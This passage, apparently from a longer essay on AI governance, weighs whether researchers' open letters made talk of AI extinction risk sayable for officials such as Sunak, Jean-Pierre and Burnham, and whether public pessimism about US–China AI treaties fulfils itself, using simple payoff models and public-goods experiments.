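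Employees could learn from that article, as from a front-page opinion poll, that their doubts were common, but not which colleagues would object if a manager proposed a release date. The Anthropic employee who had talked of quitting in 2025 would still have had to guess how many people at other companies would leave.

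## Whether fringe policy positions became sayable

In the last step of the theory, officials begin to voice policies that once seemed absurd. This step is easier to check than the others because speeches and press briefings have dates. A position is sayable when an office-holder can state it without others treating them as unserious. Politely answering a question about extinction does not meet this standard, and neither does only reporting that some experts are worried. Voicing a worry also differs from proposing a policy, since a minister can say that AI might end humanity and then ask only for more research.

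### Laughter in the briefing room

On March 30, 2023, just after the pause letter appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about it at the White House. The transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023), records him saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI. Jean-Pierre replied seriously, pointing to the principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Doocy then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good.

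The room laughed, and Jean-Pierre remarked on Peter Doocy's delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She answered that a comprehensive process was under way, and after more laughter she thanked him for the drama. The laughter made the headline of Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (2023).

On May 30, the day the one-sentence statement appeared, a reporter Jean-Pierre called Peter, probably Doocy again, asked whether President Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war. The White House transcript for that day records no laughter at the question. Jean-Pierre said the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities, but did not say whether Biden agreed. She attributed the letter to "Elon Musk and CEOs", although Musk had not signed it. The next day a reporter asked John Kirby, the National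 Security Council's spokesman, whether the council took the warning seriously. According to the White House transcript, he answered, "Yes, we're taking this extremely seriously."

The administration's stated position had barely changed. Amid the laughter in March, Jean-Pierre had also said that the administration was taking the subject very seriously. Doocy had asked his March question partly as a joke, while the May questions were serious. No spokesperson said in either month that AI could cause extinction, so none of the three briefings meets the standard for a sayable position. They show only that a question about extinction got a better reception in May.

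At the March briefing, the same reporter asked the same official two questions within a few minutes, and the room laughed only at the second. The first was about a position backed by a thousand names, and the second was about a claim backed by one. This fits the theory of open letters, but the second claim was also far more extreme. The May question combined the extreme claim with hundreds of names, and nobody laughed, which suggests that the names mattered. Still, three questions with different wording are very weak evidence.

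### From "some would call existential" to a prepared speech

British prime minister Rishi Sunak shared the May statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that he wanted to reassure people concerned by reports of an existential risk (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). His policy did not change that week. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described the government's approach as "keenly light touch".

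In June, Sunak appeared at London Tech Week alongside Demis Hassabis, who had signed the statement. When asked whether he believed there was an existential risk, Sunak talked about jobs and misuse and then, still attributing the worry to other people, about "very significant risks that some would call existential", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

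On October 26, Sunak (2023) himself said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the May statement in full. He added that he did not want to be alarmist, that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He would not have needed so many reassurances if the position had been well inside the range of acceptable policy. Still, a head of government had described the danger in a prepared speech at the Royal Society, so the worry had become sayable in Britain.

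Von der Leyen (2023) had also quoted the same sentence to the European Parliament six weeks earlier, in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*.

### Paris, February 2025

The change did not last everywhere. In February 2025, US vice president JD Vance opened a speech at a summit in Paris by setting aside safety, the theme of an earlier summit, in favor of what he called "AI opportunity" (Shivaram, 2025). He said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

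Calling concern "hand-wringing" treats worried people as unserious, which the definition of sayable rules out. Vance did add a caveat, quoted in Hodges's approving opinion piece *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025), that he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". The United States also did not sign a joint statement that more than 60 countries signed, according to the Associated Press (2025). But the statement included a pledge on access to AI, so the missing signature is weak evidence of the American position on extinction in particular.

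Kuran's inequality helps explain how a position can stop being sayable even though everyone remembers the letter. The signatures of 2023 were public in 2025, and an American official could still know that Hinton, Bengio and Altman had called extinction a serious risk. A letter can correct people's beliefs about one another, but the election had changed the rewards and penalties for repeating that warning. Someone who hoped for promotion under Vance had a new reason to keep quiet, whatever colleagues privately thought.

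### Three positions in 2026

In early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligent systems, which it describes as able to surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down, according to Common Dreams. Three and a half years earlier, reporters had laughed at an expert who wanted an indefinite pause.

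The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. It found 68% in favor and 25% against, with support from 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans. Sampling error in a poll of that size is about three points, too small to account for the majority. The description that respondents heard may have affected the result more. Few of them could have thought much about a bill announced the week before, and opponents had hardly begun to argue against it.

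Sanders has long taken positions that most senators avoid, so his support is weak evidence that a pause has entered the mainstream. A sponsor with more to lose would be stronger evidence. William Lawrence, who became the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan in August, also called for a pause on AI models and data centers. He held no office, but he evidently did not expect the position to ruin his chances in the general election.

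British prime minister Andy Burnham's position is more moderate, but he holds a more powerful office. On November 30 he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. The announcement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham made it a goal of British foreign policy to prevent the loss of control that Sunak had presented as an unlikely extreme.

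The Trump administration has not agreed to slow down. The Pentagon's chief technology officer dismissed the warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation as a "doom loop", and many people believe a pause would give China an advantage. In late 2026, a British prime minister could therefore make human control of AI a diplomatic priority, but an American official who called for a slowdown would have been contradicting the administration.

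### What else changed at the same time

Officials had many reasons besides the letters to talk about AI in the spring of 2023. ChatGPT was a few months old, and GPT-4 had come out about two weeks before Doocy's question. In May, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon fooled thousands of people. Two weeks before the one-sentence statement, Altman told the Senate that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and suggested licenses, according to Good Morning America's *AI leaders warn technology poses risk of extinction*. Sunak had discussed AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan. Jobs were also a concern, and he mentioned them first when asked about existential risk.

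The White House was also active on AI before the statement. Asked in early April whether AI was dangerous, Biden replied, "It remains to be seen. Could be" (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products*). On May 4 the administration announced new measures on AI. An official introduced them by saying that the pace of innovation was accelerating (White House, 2023, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements*).

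The companies were also lobbying. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak, and technology executives met Biden's team at the White House. If the three chief executives told Sunak about existential risk directly, he may not have needed an open letter to hear about it.

Other possible causes in 2026 included the breach of Hugging Face and voters' anger about data centers, which had helped Lawrence win the nomination. With an election in November, politicians could expect to gain votes by calling for restrictions on AI companies, even if no employee had signed anything.

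To separate a letter's effect from other influences, researchers could check whether officials cite the letter, whether their language changes within days of its publication, and whether that change is greater than in places or on issues without a letter.

### Officials who quote the letter

Sunak and von der Leyen both quoted the statement word for word, which meets the citation test for Britain and the European Union. Sunak also used the quotation to argue that when so many of the technology's biggest developers were themselves warning of these risks, leaders had a responsibility to act. Without the signatures, he would have had to defend the claim on his own authority.

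A speechwriter can also add a quotation to support a decision that the government has already made. The two speeches contain a hint of this. Von der Leyen followed the quotation by urging the quick adoption of the AI Act, which her Commission had proposed long before the statement. She and Sunak then both called for an international panel of experts on AI, modeled on the body that assesses climate science. The statement gave them a reason for concern, but it deliberately left out policies and proposed neither measure, so the idea for the panel must have come from elsewhere.

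Even a decorative quotation from the letter gives some support to the theory of open letters, because an official who had already decided to talk about the danger publicly, and used the signatures as political cover, would be acting as the theory predicts. The quotation is poor evidence only for the stronger claim that the letter changed what the government did.

American officials fail this test. They responded to the letters by describing existing policy. In March 2023 Jean-Pierre answered questions about the pause letter by citing a blueprint from the previous October, and in May both she and Kirby pointed to a meeting that had already happened.

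In September 2026 Sanders cited the warnings of AI employees, writing that "the very people building this technology" admitted that it could threaten humanity's future. But he and Casar had announced their bill the week before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's posts and the replies to them cannot have prompted it, though they gave Sanders a better argument for it. *Pacing the Frontier*, published about five weeks before the announcement, could have played a part, but the bill went well beyond it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

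### Six days too early

Timing at first seems to be the best evidence that the letters had an effect, since Jean-Pierre, Kirby and Sunak all responded to the May statement almost immediately. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, the legal scholar Sanchez Graells (2023) thought that recent claims about existential risk had jolted Sunak into action.

However, Sunak's government had used the same language before the statement appeared. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint account of his meeting with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on May 24, six days before the statement, says that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The funding also predates the statement. The same account mentions a taskforce with an initial £100 million, which Sunak presented in October as the start of the work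 that the AI Safety Institute would take further.

Existential threats came last in a list on May 24, and a week later Sunak was answering questions solely about them. The statement therefore probably made the subject more prominent in Britain rather than newly sayable. The three executives at the meeting also signed the statement, so the two events are not independent. The executives may have raised the danger with Sunak in private and then helped make it safer for him to discuss in public.

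The quick replies are weaker evidence than they seem, because reporters had asked for them. Reporters ask about any newsworthy event, and a press secretary has to say something. An official raising extinction for the first time, unprompted and soon after a letter, would be better evidence. Sunak's tweet comes closest, but he had already put his name to the phrase "existential threats". The speeches that quoted the statement were unprompted, but they came three and a half and nearly five months later, when much else could have influenced them.

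| Episode | Cites a letter or warning? | Soon afterwards? | Earlier signs of the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirby, May 31, 2023 | Only in reply to a question | Next day | "Very seriously" in March; meeting with chief executives in May |
| Sunak's first response, May 2023 | Yes | Yes | "Existential threats" on May 24 |
| Von der Leyen, September 2023 | Quotes it in full | No | AI Act already proposed |
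| Sunak's speech, October 2023 | Quotes it in full | No | £100 million taskforce |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Sanders does, after announcing the bill | Before Coxon's posts, five weeks after the July letter | Anger about data centers |

### No country without a letter

The most convincing test would compare places that received a letter with places that did not. This is impossible for the 2023 statement because it appeared online and in newspapers around the world on the same day. Officials in London, Brussels and Washington could all read it, so it cannot explain why they responded differently. It also cannot explain why American officials took the subject seriously under one president and their successors mocked it under the next.

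A comparison between issues is more practical. Suppose that members of a parliament mentioned extinction from AI 4 times in the month before the statement and 40 times in the month after, while mentions of AI and jobs rose from 50 to 100. General interest in AI could explain a doubling, which would bring mentions of extinction to 8. Something specific to extinction, such as the statement, would have to explain the other 32. Repeating the count for several parliaments, and for the pause letter two months earlier, would show whether mentions jumped each time.

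Hinton's interviews in May also concerned extinction, so they would inflate the 32. A letter might lead politicians to talk more about AI in general, including jobs, in which case the comparison would understate the letter's effect. But such a count could at least provide evidence that the letters had no effect, which a collection of quotations from speeches cannot do.

On present evidence, the letters pass the citation test in Europe, pass the timing test only for reactions that reporters or the news had prompted, and have not been put to the comparison test. They more plausibly gave cover to officials who were already concerned than caused that concern.

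### Positions that stay unadopted

Even so, a skeptic could object that this changes little, because officials can voice a position for years without acting on it. For example, in the same speech in which Sunak quoted the warning about extinction, he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Instead, he offered a safety institute to test new models and a summit at Bletchley Park, to which he invited China. These were real measures, but none required a company to stop anything.

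Burnham may be doing something similar. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September. If other countries refuse to agree on the principles, the bill could be delayed for years.

The objection is sound against anyone who treats a politician's words as the goal. It is weaker against the theory itself, which is only that a letter makes it easier for officials to speak. Speaking is usually a necessary step, because legislators can rarely pass a bill that nobody dares to propose. But it is not enough, even with public support. In the Data for Progress poll, 63% of Republican voters supported a pause that a Republican administration has not adopted. If politicians mostly follow voters,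 as the Mackinac Center holds, the gap between public opinion and policy should eventually narrow, unless the support proves shallow once opponents have made their case.

Governments can also act on a danger without adopting the language of the people who warn about it. Nolan reported in the same article that the Trump administration had restricted several frontier models in the two months before late July 2026. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. These orders limited who could use the models but did not stop the companies from developing new ones. They still interfered with the companies more directly than anything Sunak announced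 after quoting the letter.

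## The argument that public pessimism about treaties fulfils itself

If an open letter can raise people's estimates of how many others will act with them, a prominent person who declares an AI treaty impossible might lower those estimates. The argument that such pessimism fulfils itself has four steps:

1. A government gains from limiting advanced AI only if its rivals do the same, so it will cooperate only if it expects them to.
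2. Prominent people say in public that the rivals will refuse.
3. Each government hears this and knows that the others have heard it too.
4. Each then expects the others to hold back and withdraws its own effort, so the prediction comes true.

### A ten-point drop in confidence

The game between Ana and Ben also describes two governments. If both limit AI, each gains *b*. A government that limits AI alone loses *c*, because its rival pulls ahead. Limiting AI is worthwhile only if the chance that the other government will do the same is higher than *c* / (*b* + *c*). With *b* = 4 and *c* = 6, the threshold is 0.6.

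Suppose a government gains 4 if both sides keep a treaty and loses 6 if only it does. If it thinks the other side has a 0.65 chance of cooperating, it expects to gain 0.65 × 4 − 0.35 × 6, or 0.5, so it cooperates. Then a respected figure announces that the other side will never agree, and the government's estimate falls to 0.55. Its expected payoff becomes −0.5, so it no longer cooperates. Its preferences have not changed, and it would still gain 4 if both sides kept the treaty.

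If both governments heard the announcement, their estimates may fall much further. Each can work out that the other's estimate has probably dropped below 0.6 too, and that the other will therefore stay out. Both should then put the chance of cooperation near zero, and they will be right because both will stay out.

The example works only because the governments started close to the threshold. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would change nothing, and a government that began at 0.3 would already have given up. A careful listener would also move from 0.65 to 0.55 only if she thought the announcement was about one and a half times as likely when the other side is going to refuse as when it is going to cooperate. If the speaker would say the same thing in either case, her estimate should not change.

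Forecasts about treaties are also easy to misread. If two governments each have an independent 65% chance of cooperating, the chance that both will is about 42%, so an honest analyst would say that a treaty will probably fail. A minister who mistook 42% for the chance that the other side would cooperate would stay out, even though the actual chance, 65%, is high enough to justify joining.

More fundamentally, the argument assumes that a government would rather cooperate than race against a rival that holds back. If racing alone brings a gain of *g*, the threshold rises to *c* / (*b* + *c* − *g*). With *g* = 2 it is 0.75, and once *g* is greater than 4 it exceeds 1, so no amount of trust is enough. A government in that position would keep racing even if its rivals stopped, although it may say that it can't stop because they won't.

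### What the pessimists said

On January 26, 2026, Dario Amodei published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wrote that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. He did not see "how we could possibly convince them to stop", citing the technology's enormous value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a halt.

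This casts doubt on a substantial slowdown as well as a ban. But Amodei did see a path to a "slight moderation", in which democracies could deny autocracies advanced chips for a few years, then use part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. This plan does not require China's consent, so it gives no one a reason to think China is more willing to cooperate.

Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei criticized people who predict that AI will inevitably destroy humanity for mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. A reader on LessWrong objected that predicting whether countries could cooperate on a slowdown is about as hard as predicting whether AI will turn out misaligned. The objection is fair, because Amodei's forecast about authoritarian states is also an argument from incentives.

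Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the point more bluntly on September 8, the day Jacob Coxon resigned. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He was speaking at an event hosted by the conservative outlet Breitbart (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). In June he had called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

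Bessent also said that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". In the model, this is a claim about *c*, the loss from being overtaken. If *b* is still 4 but *c* is 96, a government needs to be more than 96% sure that the other side will cooperate before it does so itself. Someone who accepts that estimate would refuse to pause even if she thought China very likely to join in.

Americans probably learned little about China from his remark, since a Treasury secretary who wants to win the race might say it whatever he knew of Beijing's intentions. Beijing could learn more, because "we can't pause" describes the speaker's own government. A Chinese official who had thought an American pause possible had good reason to think it less likely. If the official then said publicly that China couldn't pause because the Americans wouldn't, Washington would have the confirmation it had lacked that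 China wouldn't pause. The argument is most convincing for exchanges like this one, in which each side predicts that the other won't pause and thereby announces that it won't either.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made the third statement in September 2025, in the LessWrong debate about whether employees should call for a ban. He wrote that even if a ban was nice in theory, he did not think it was "remotely politically tractable". He also expected governments to implement it badly even if some important people supported it. Bad implementation would lower *b*, the value of a treaty that both sides join. If *b* fell from 4 to 1, the threshold would rise from 60% to about 86%, and reassurance about other countries' intentions would do little to change his mind.

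### Soares's reply

Nate Soares answered that when employees hide their views because they think the world won't stop, they contribute to "a self-fulfilling prophecy". World leaders look to the AI companies for signs of danger and find researchers who seem to accept the race. The leaders conclude that the situation is under control and do nothing, which appears to confirm that the world was never going to act.

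In Soares's account, leaders fail to act because they underestimate the danger, whereas in the four-step argument they understand it but expect other countries to refuse. An employee can correct the first mistake by describing the risk honestly, even while adding that a treaty is unlikely, but correcting the second requires evidence that other parties are willing to cooperate.

Soares said his case did not depend on whether a halt was feasible. He thought leaders who understood the problem would respond somewhat more sensibly in many ways that are hard to predict. Even without a treaty, they might sabotage one another's most dangerous projects out of fear for their own lives. On this view, even if Nanda's doubts about a ban are correct, they are a poor reason for employees to keep quiet about wanting one.

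Ishual and Bagiński, whose post started the debate, came closer to the four-step argument. They compared the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. Hunters who have heard nothing from the others go after rabbits. Ishual and Bagiński pointed out that the United States kept building nuclear warheads instead of cutting its arsenal unilaterally, but made clear that it would prefer a verified agreement. They wanted AI companies' employees to take a similar position.

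### Talks that went ahead anyway

Less than three weeks after Bessent said China would not pause, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent presented the dialogue in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they would alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

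Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

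These agreements are evidence against the broadest version of the argument, in which a prominent official's pessimism ends cooperation in general. Bessent was openly pessimistic about a pause and then helped negotiate with the same rival. But none of the agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, so they can't show whether pessimism has prevented a slowdown.

The model could explain why the smaller agreements survived. A country that shares an incident report loses little if the other side doesn't reciprocate. If the benefit of mutual sharing is 1 and the loss is 0.25, sharing is worthwhile whenever the chance of cooperation is above 20%. Confidence could fall from 65% to 55%, or even to 25%, without ending the exchange.

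Preferences may explain the lack of a slowdown better than beliefs do. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, which suggests that he saw a large gain in racing. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called on the two countries to address security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi did not offer to pause, and a government that is behind has an obvious interest in coordination. Still, the public record of that week shows Trump as more reluctant to coordinate than Xi.

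### A ban now and an agreement with conditions

The statements by Amodei, Bessent, Nanda and Trump are often narrower than the claim that no treaty on AI is possible:

| Speaker | What he rejected or doubted | What he supported |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda, September 2025 | That a ban is politically achievable | Preparing the option of a coordinated change of pace (July 2026) |
| Amodei, January 2026 | That anyone could stop or substantially slow AI | Using export controls to gain time for more careful development |
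| Bessent, September 2026 | An American pause, because China would not join | Talks with China on testing, and incident alerts |
| Trump, November 2026 | Global rules that could constrain AI | "Minimum guardrails" agreed with China |

Bessent's reason for refusing to pause is a good objection to pausing alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that binds each side only while the other complies, since a country that discovered cheating could resume work. If inspectors would catch a violation early enough to reduce *c* from 6 to 1, the threshold would fall from 60% to 20%, and the drop from 0.65 to 0.55 would no longer cross it.

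The main factual disagreement is whether inspectors could do this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues that they could. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in late July 2026, he estimated that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that countries could declare to each other. The first verification hardware would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new center.

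Amodei, by contrast, saw no meaningful enforcement mechanism. One skeptic in the LessWrong discussion of his essay expected people to disguise AI systems by spreading them over many machines, and doubted that a slowdown starting today would stay stable for more than five to ten years. Another participant replied that training a powerful model still takes many chips, however widely a developer scatters them, and that chip factories are hard to hide. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips required, so an agreement based on counting them would gradually weaken, but even a seven-year treaty would be worth something.

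Some people who oppose a pause would accept a conditional agreement. In the 2025 debate, an OpenAI employee who was happy to be speeding up AI rejected any pause, partly because it would deprive people of the technology's benefits. But the employee would "happily support" banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. An organizer who asked only about an immediate ban would count this person as an opponent and underestimate how many people might support an agreement that took effect later.

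### Kokotajlo's revised odds

People can also become more optimistic about coordination. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommended a verified deal between the United States and China that would ban runaway automation of AI research and delay superintelligence until about 2040. They put the chance that governments would do this, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.

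When *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in late July, Kokotajlo revised his probabilities for the scenario's five possible futures and became substantially more optimistic, as Mowshowitz recorded. He said he was responding largely to that day's news, but also to about two months of other evidence. On August 3 he told Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, that the letter was "very encouraging". Until recently, he said, the companies had basically planned to race ahead without slowing down for safety. He saw the letter, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for it, as a sign that this might be changing.

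This supports the second and third steps of the argument, though with optimism rather than pessimism, because a public signal about willingness to cooperate changed an informed observer's forecast overnight. Mowshowitz also became more hopeful, because of what the letter might achieve and because he had not known such a letter could get so much support. But neither man decides whether a country cooperates. Both already favored preparing for a slowdown, and most of the signatures came from American companies, so the letter was little evidence about China.

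Kokotajlo's behavior before the letter is hard to reconcile with the fourth step, in which pessimism leads people to withdraw their effort. He gave his own plan at most a 20% chance and spent months working on it anyway. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," he told Axios for *First look*, even for an audience that is probably not going to listen. By the formula, an effort with a 20% chance is worthwhile if success would gain more than four times what failure would lose. At 5%, the gain must be more than 19 times the loss. Writing a scenario takes a small team some time, and Kokotajlo believes it might help save humanity, so the ratio is easily high enough. A government that feared being overtaken would have far more to lose if its effort failed.

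He has also changed his mind about who should move first. He now thinks a deal becomes more likely once the United States has put a good version of the rules into effect at home, and he regrets that almost nothing important happens before the deal in his scenario. Advocates of a hard line on China say the United States cannot regulate its own companies until China agrees to do the same. Kokotajlo argues that slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. If he is right, *c* is smaller than Bessent assumes, and the United States could take a first step without being sure that China would follow.

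### How pessimism differs from a letter of concern

Pessimism about treaties carries little stigma, unlike fear of extinction. A Treasury secretary can voice it at a press event, and the foreign policy experts who expected fragmented AI governance had no evident reason to hide it. There are therefore few secret pessimists who would speak up after hearing someone publicly call a treaty impossible. If such a statement has any effect, it works by persuading people or by changing what they expect of one another.

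The hidden opinion may be willingness to cooperate. In the 2025 debate, one participant wrote that they had often supported a global ban or pause in conversation, but did not think they had ever said so explicitly in public. Another supported a ban but found it hard to picture governments enforcing one. The Anthropic employee who might have quit if enough people at rival companies felt the same way was also conditionally willing to cooperate, and nobody outside the company could have guessed the condition from the employee's job. These are only a few self-selected people on one website, but if they are typical, "I would stop if the others did" is the statement most likely to reveal something new, because people say it less often than "this is dangerous" or "nobody will stop".

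The two kinds of statement also need different amounts of agreement to have an effect. A letter has to embolden many people at once, whereas a treaty between two countries fails as soon as one of them loses confidence. A private briefing to a single president could end it, even if the other side heard nothing and remained willing. Pessimism can therefore do damage without becoming common knowledge, although publicity makes the damage harder to repair, because a president who changed her mind would also have to convince the other side that she had.

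The audience is also different, because only a few governments can make a treaty on advanced AI, and they can form their own view of each other through diplomats, intelligence agencies and direct talks. Xi is unlikely to base his estimate of American intentions on a safety researcher's blog comment, but he may give some weight to a statement by the Treasury secretary. So the argument is more plausible for Bessent than for Nanda, and Amodei falls somewhere between them.

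Researchers may still influence whether a government looks into the possibility at all. One of the 2025 post's co-authors had heard that some politicians, after learning about the danger, ask whether experts support stopping. An official who hears only that a ban is hopeless may never ask the diplomats whether the other side would talk.

A pessimistic forecast can also prompt work that proves it wrong. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* called for tools for slowing down together because everyone was reluctant to slow down alone. Amodei signed it six months after listing the lack of an enforcement mechanism among the reasons nobody could stop AI. He may still have seen this as an obstacle, since the letter asked the American government to help remove it. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had already written that policymakers were "unusually open" to bold measures. He proposed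 a coalition of democracies that other countries could join by meeting its standards, and hoped that the whole world eventually would.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that governments should make international coordination a top priority. The writer Robin Sloan quoted this in *Pacing consensus* (2026) and doubted that such an abstract issue could excite voters, but concluded that the world's technocrats had to try anyway. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Readers could take that as a reason to give up or, since governments did conclude those treaties, as a reason to start early.

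Listeners are more likely to make the extra effort if they think the bad outcome is avoidable. "We will fail unless we build a way to verify compliance" gives them something to do, while "The Chinese won't pause" does so only if someone asks what would change China's mind.

### The case for saying it anyway

The pessimists can reply that their forecast may be true, in which case it saves effort for plans that can work. Suppose a campaign for a ban has a 2% chance of achieving something worth 100, and the same people could instead campaign for transparency rules, with a 40% chance of achieving something worth 20. The expected values are 2 and 8. Someone who persuades the campaigners to switch has made the world safer, even if doing so also ensures that nobody achieves a ban. Nanda reasoned in roughly this way when he said he would rather advocate policies that were more likely to happen.

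This calculation treats the 2% as fixed. If the chance would rise to 10% once the whole field supported a ban, a joint campaign would be worth 10, more than the transparency rules. The 2% forecast would then be accurate only because people believed it. An observer who sees no ban and little support for one can't tell whether the cause was hopeless or people wrongly abandoned it.

False optimism also does harm, because a researcher who wrongly tells officials that China is ready to sign will find them less attentive the next time. One participant in the 2025 debate had signed the 2023 pause letter but later found it somewhat premature. This person worried that early calls for a pause could use up political will that people would need later, when the evidence of danger would be clearer and AI systems could help with safety research during the pause. A co-author of the post answered that experts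 can leave the timing to others. The one-sentence statement of 2023 set no deadline, so nobody could accuse its signatories of raising a false alarm when a year passed without disaster.

A campaign to discourage pessimistic statements would also defeat its own purpose. If colleagues had pressed Nanda to keep his doubts to himself for the sake of morale, they would have been asking him to falsify his opinion. Officials who later found out would have reason to distrust every hopeful statement from the field, including the honest ones.

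Pessimists can avoid most of this conflict by saying exactly what they doubt. Bessent could have said that the United States would not pause alone but would consider a pause that both countries could verify. That would have rejected a unilateral pause just as firmly, and a Chinese official who heard it would have had less reason to give up on a joint one. But he could have said it honestly only if his government was willing to consider such a pause.

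## Experiments on pessimism and cooperation

The argument that pessimism about treaties is self-fulfilling depends on the claim that people cooperate less when they expect others not to cooperate. Economists have tested this claim with games played for money, and other researchers have tested whether gloomy messages make people do less. Hardly any of this work concerns AI, and much of it comes from research on climate change.

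### Giving as much as the others give

In a public-goods game, each player can keep money or put it into a common project that benefits the whole group. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports an experiment in which 44 students in Zurich played one in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. If all four contributed everything, each finished with 32 tokens instead of 20, but a player who kept everything while the other three contributed everything finished with 44. A purely selfish player would therefore contribute nothing, whatever the others did. A government would be in the same position if it gained so much from racing alone that it would keep racing even if it fully trusted the others to stop.

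The students filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. The table determined the real contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so careless answers could cost money. Half of the students gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing in every case. Six matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less, a little like the Hong Kong students who stayed home when they expected a large march.

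For half the students, then, low contributions by others were reason enough to give less, even though matching the others earned them nothing. This supports the first step of the argument. The same behavior can also prove a pessimist right without the pessimist having caused the decline. If all four members match the others exactly, any level of giving sustains itself, and an announcement that people will give 5 tokens instead of 15 could make that happen. But suppose one member never gives and the other three each give 80% of the average they last saw from the rest of the group. If those three start at 10 tokens, they drop to 5.3, then 2.8, then 1.5, whatever anyone announces.

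The second group is more realistic. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this is why contributions decline in almost all public-goods experiments with repeated rounds.

### Citizens who do not wait for other countries

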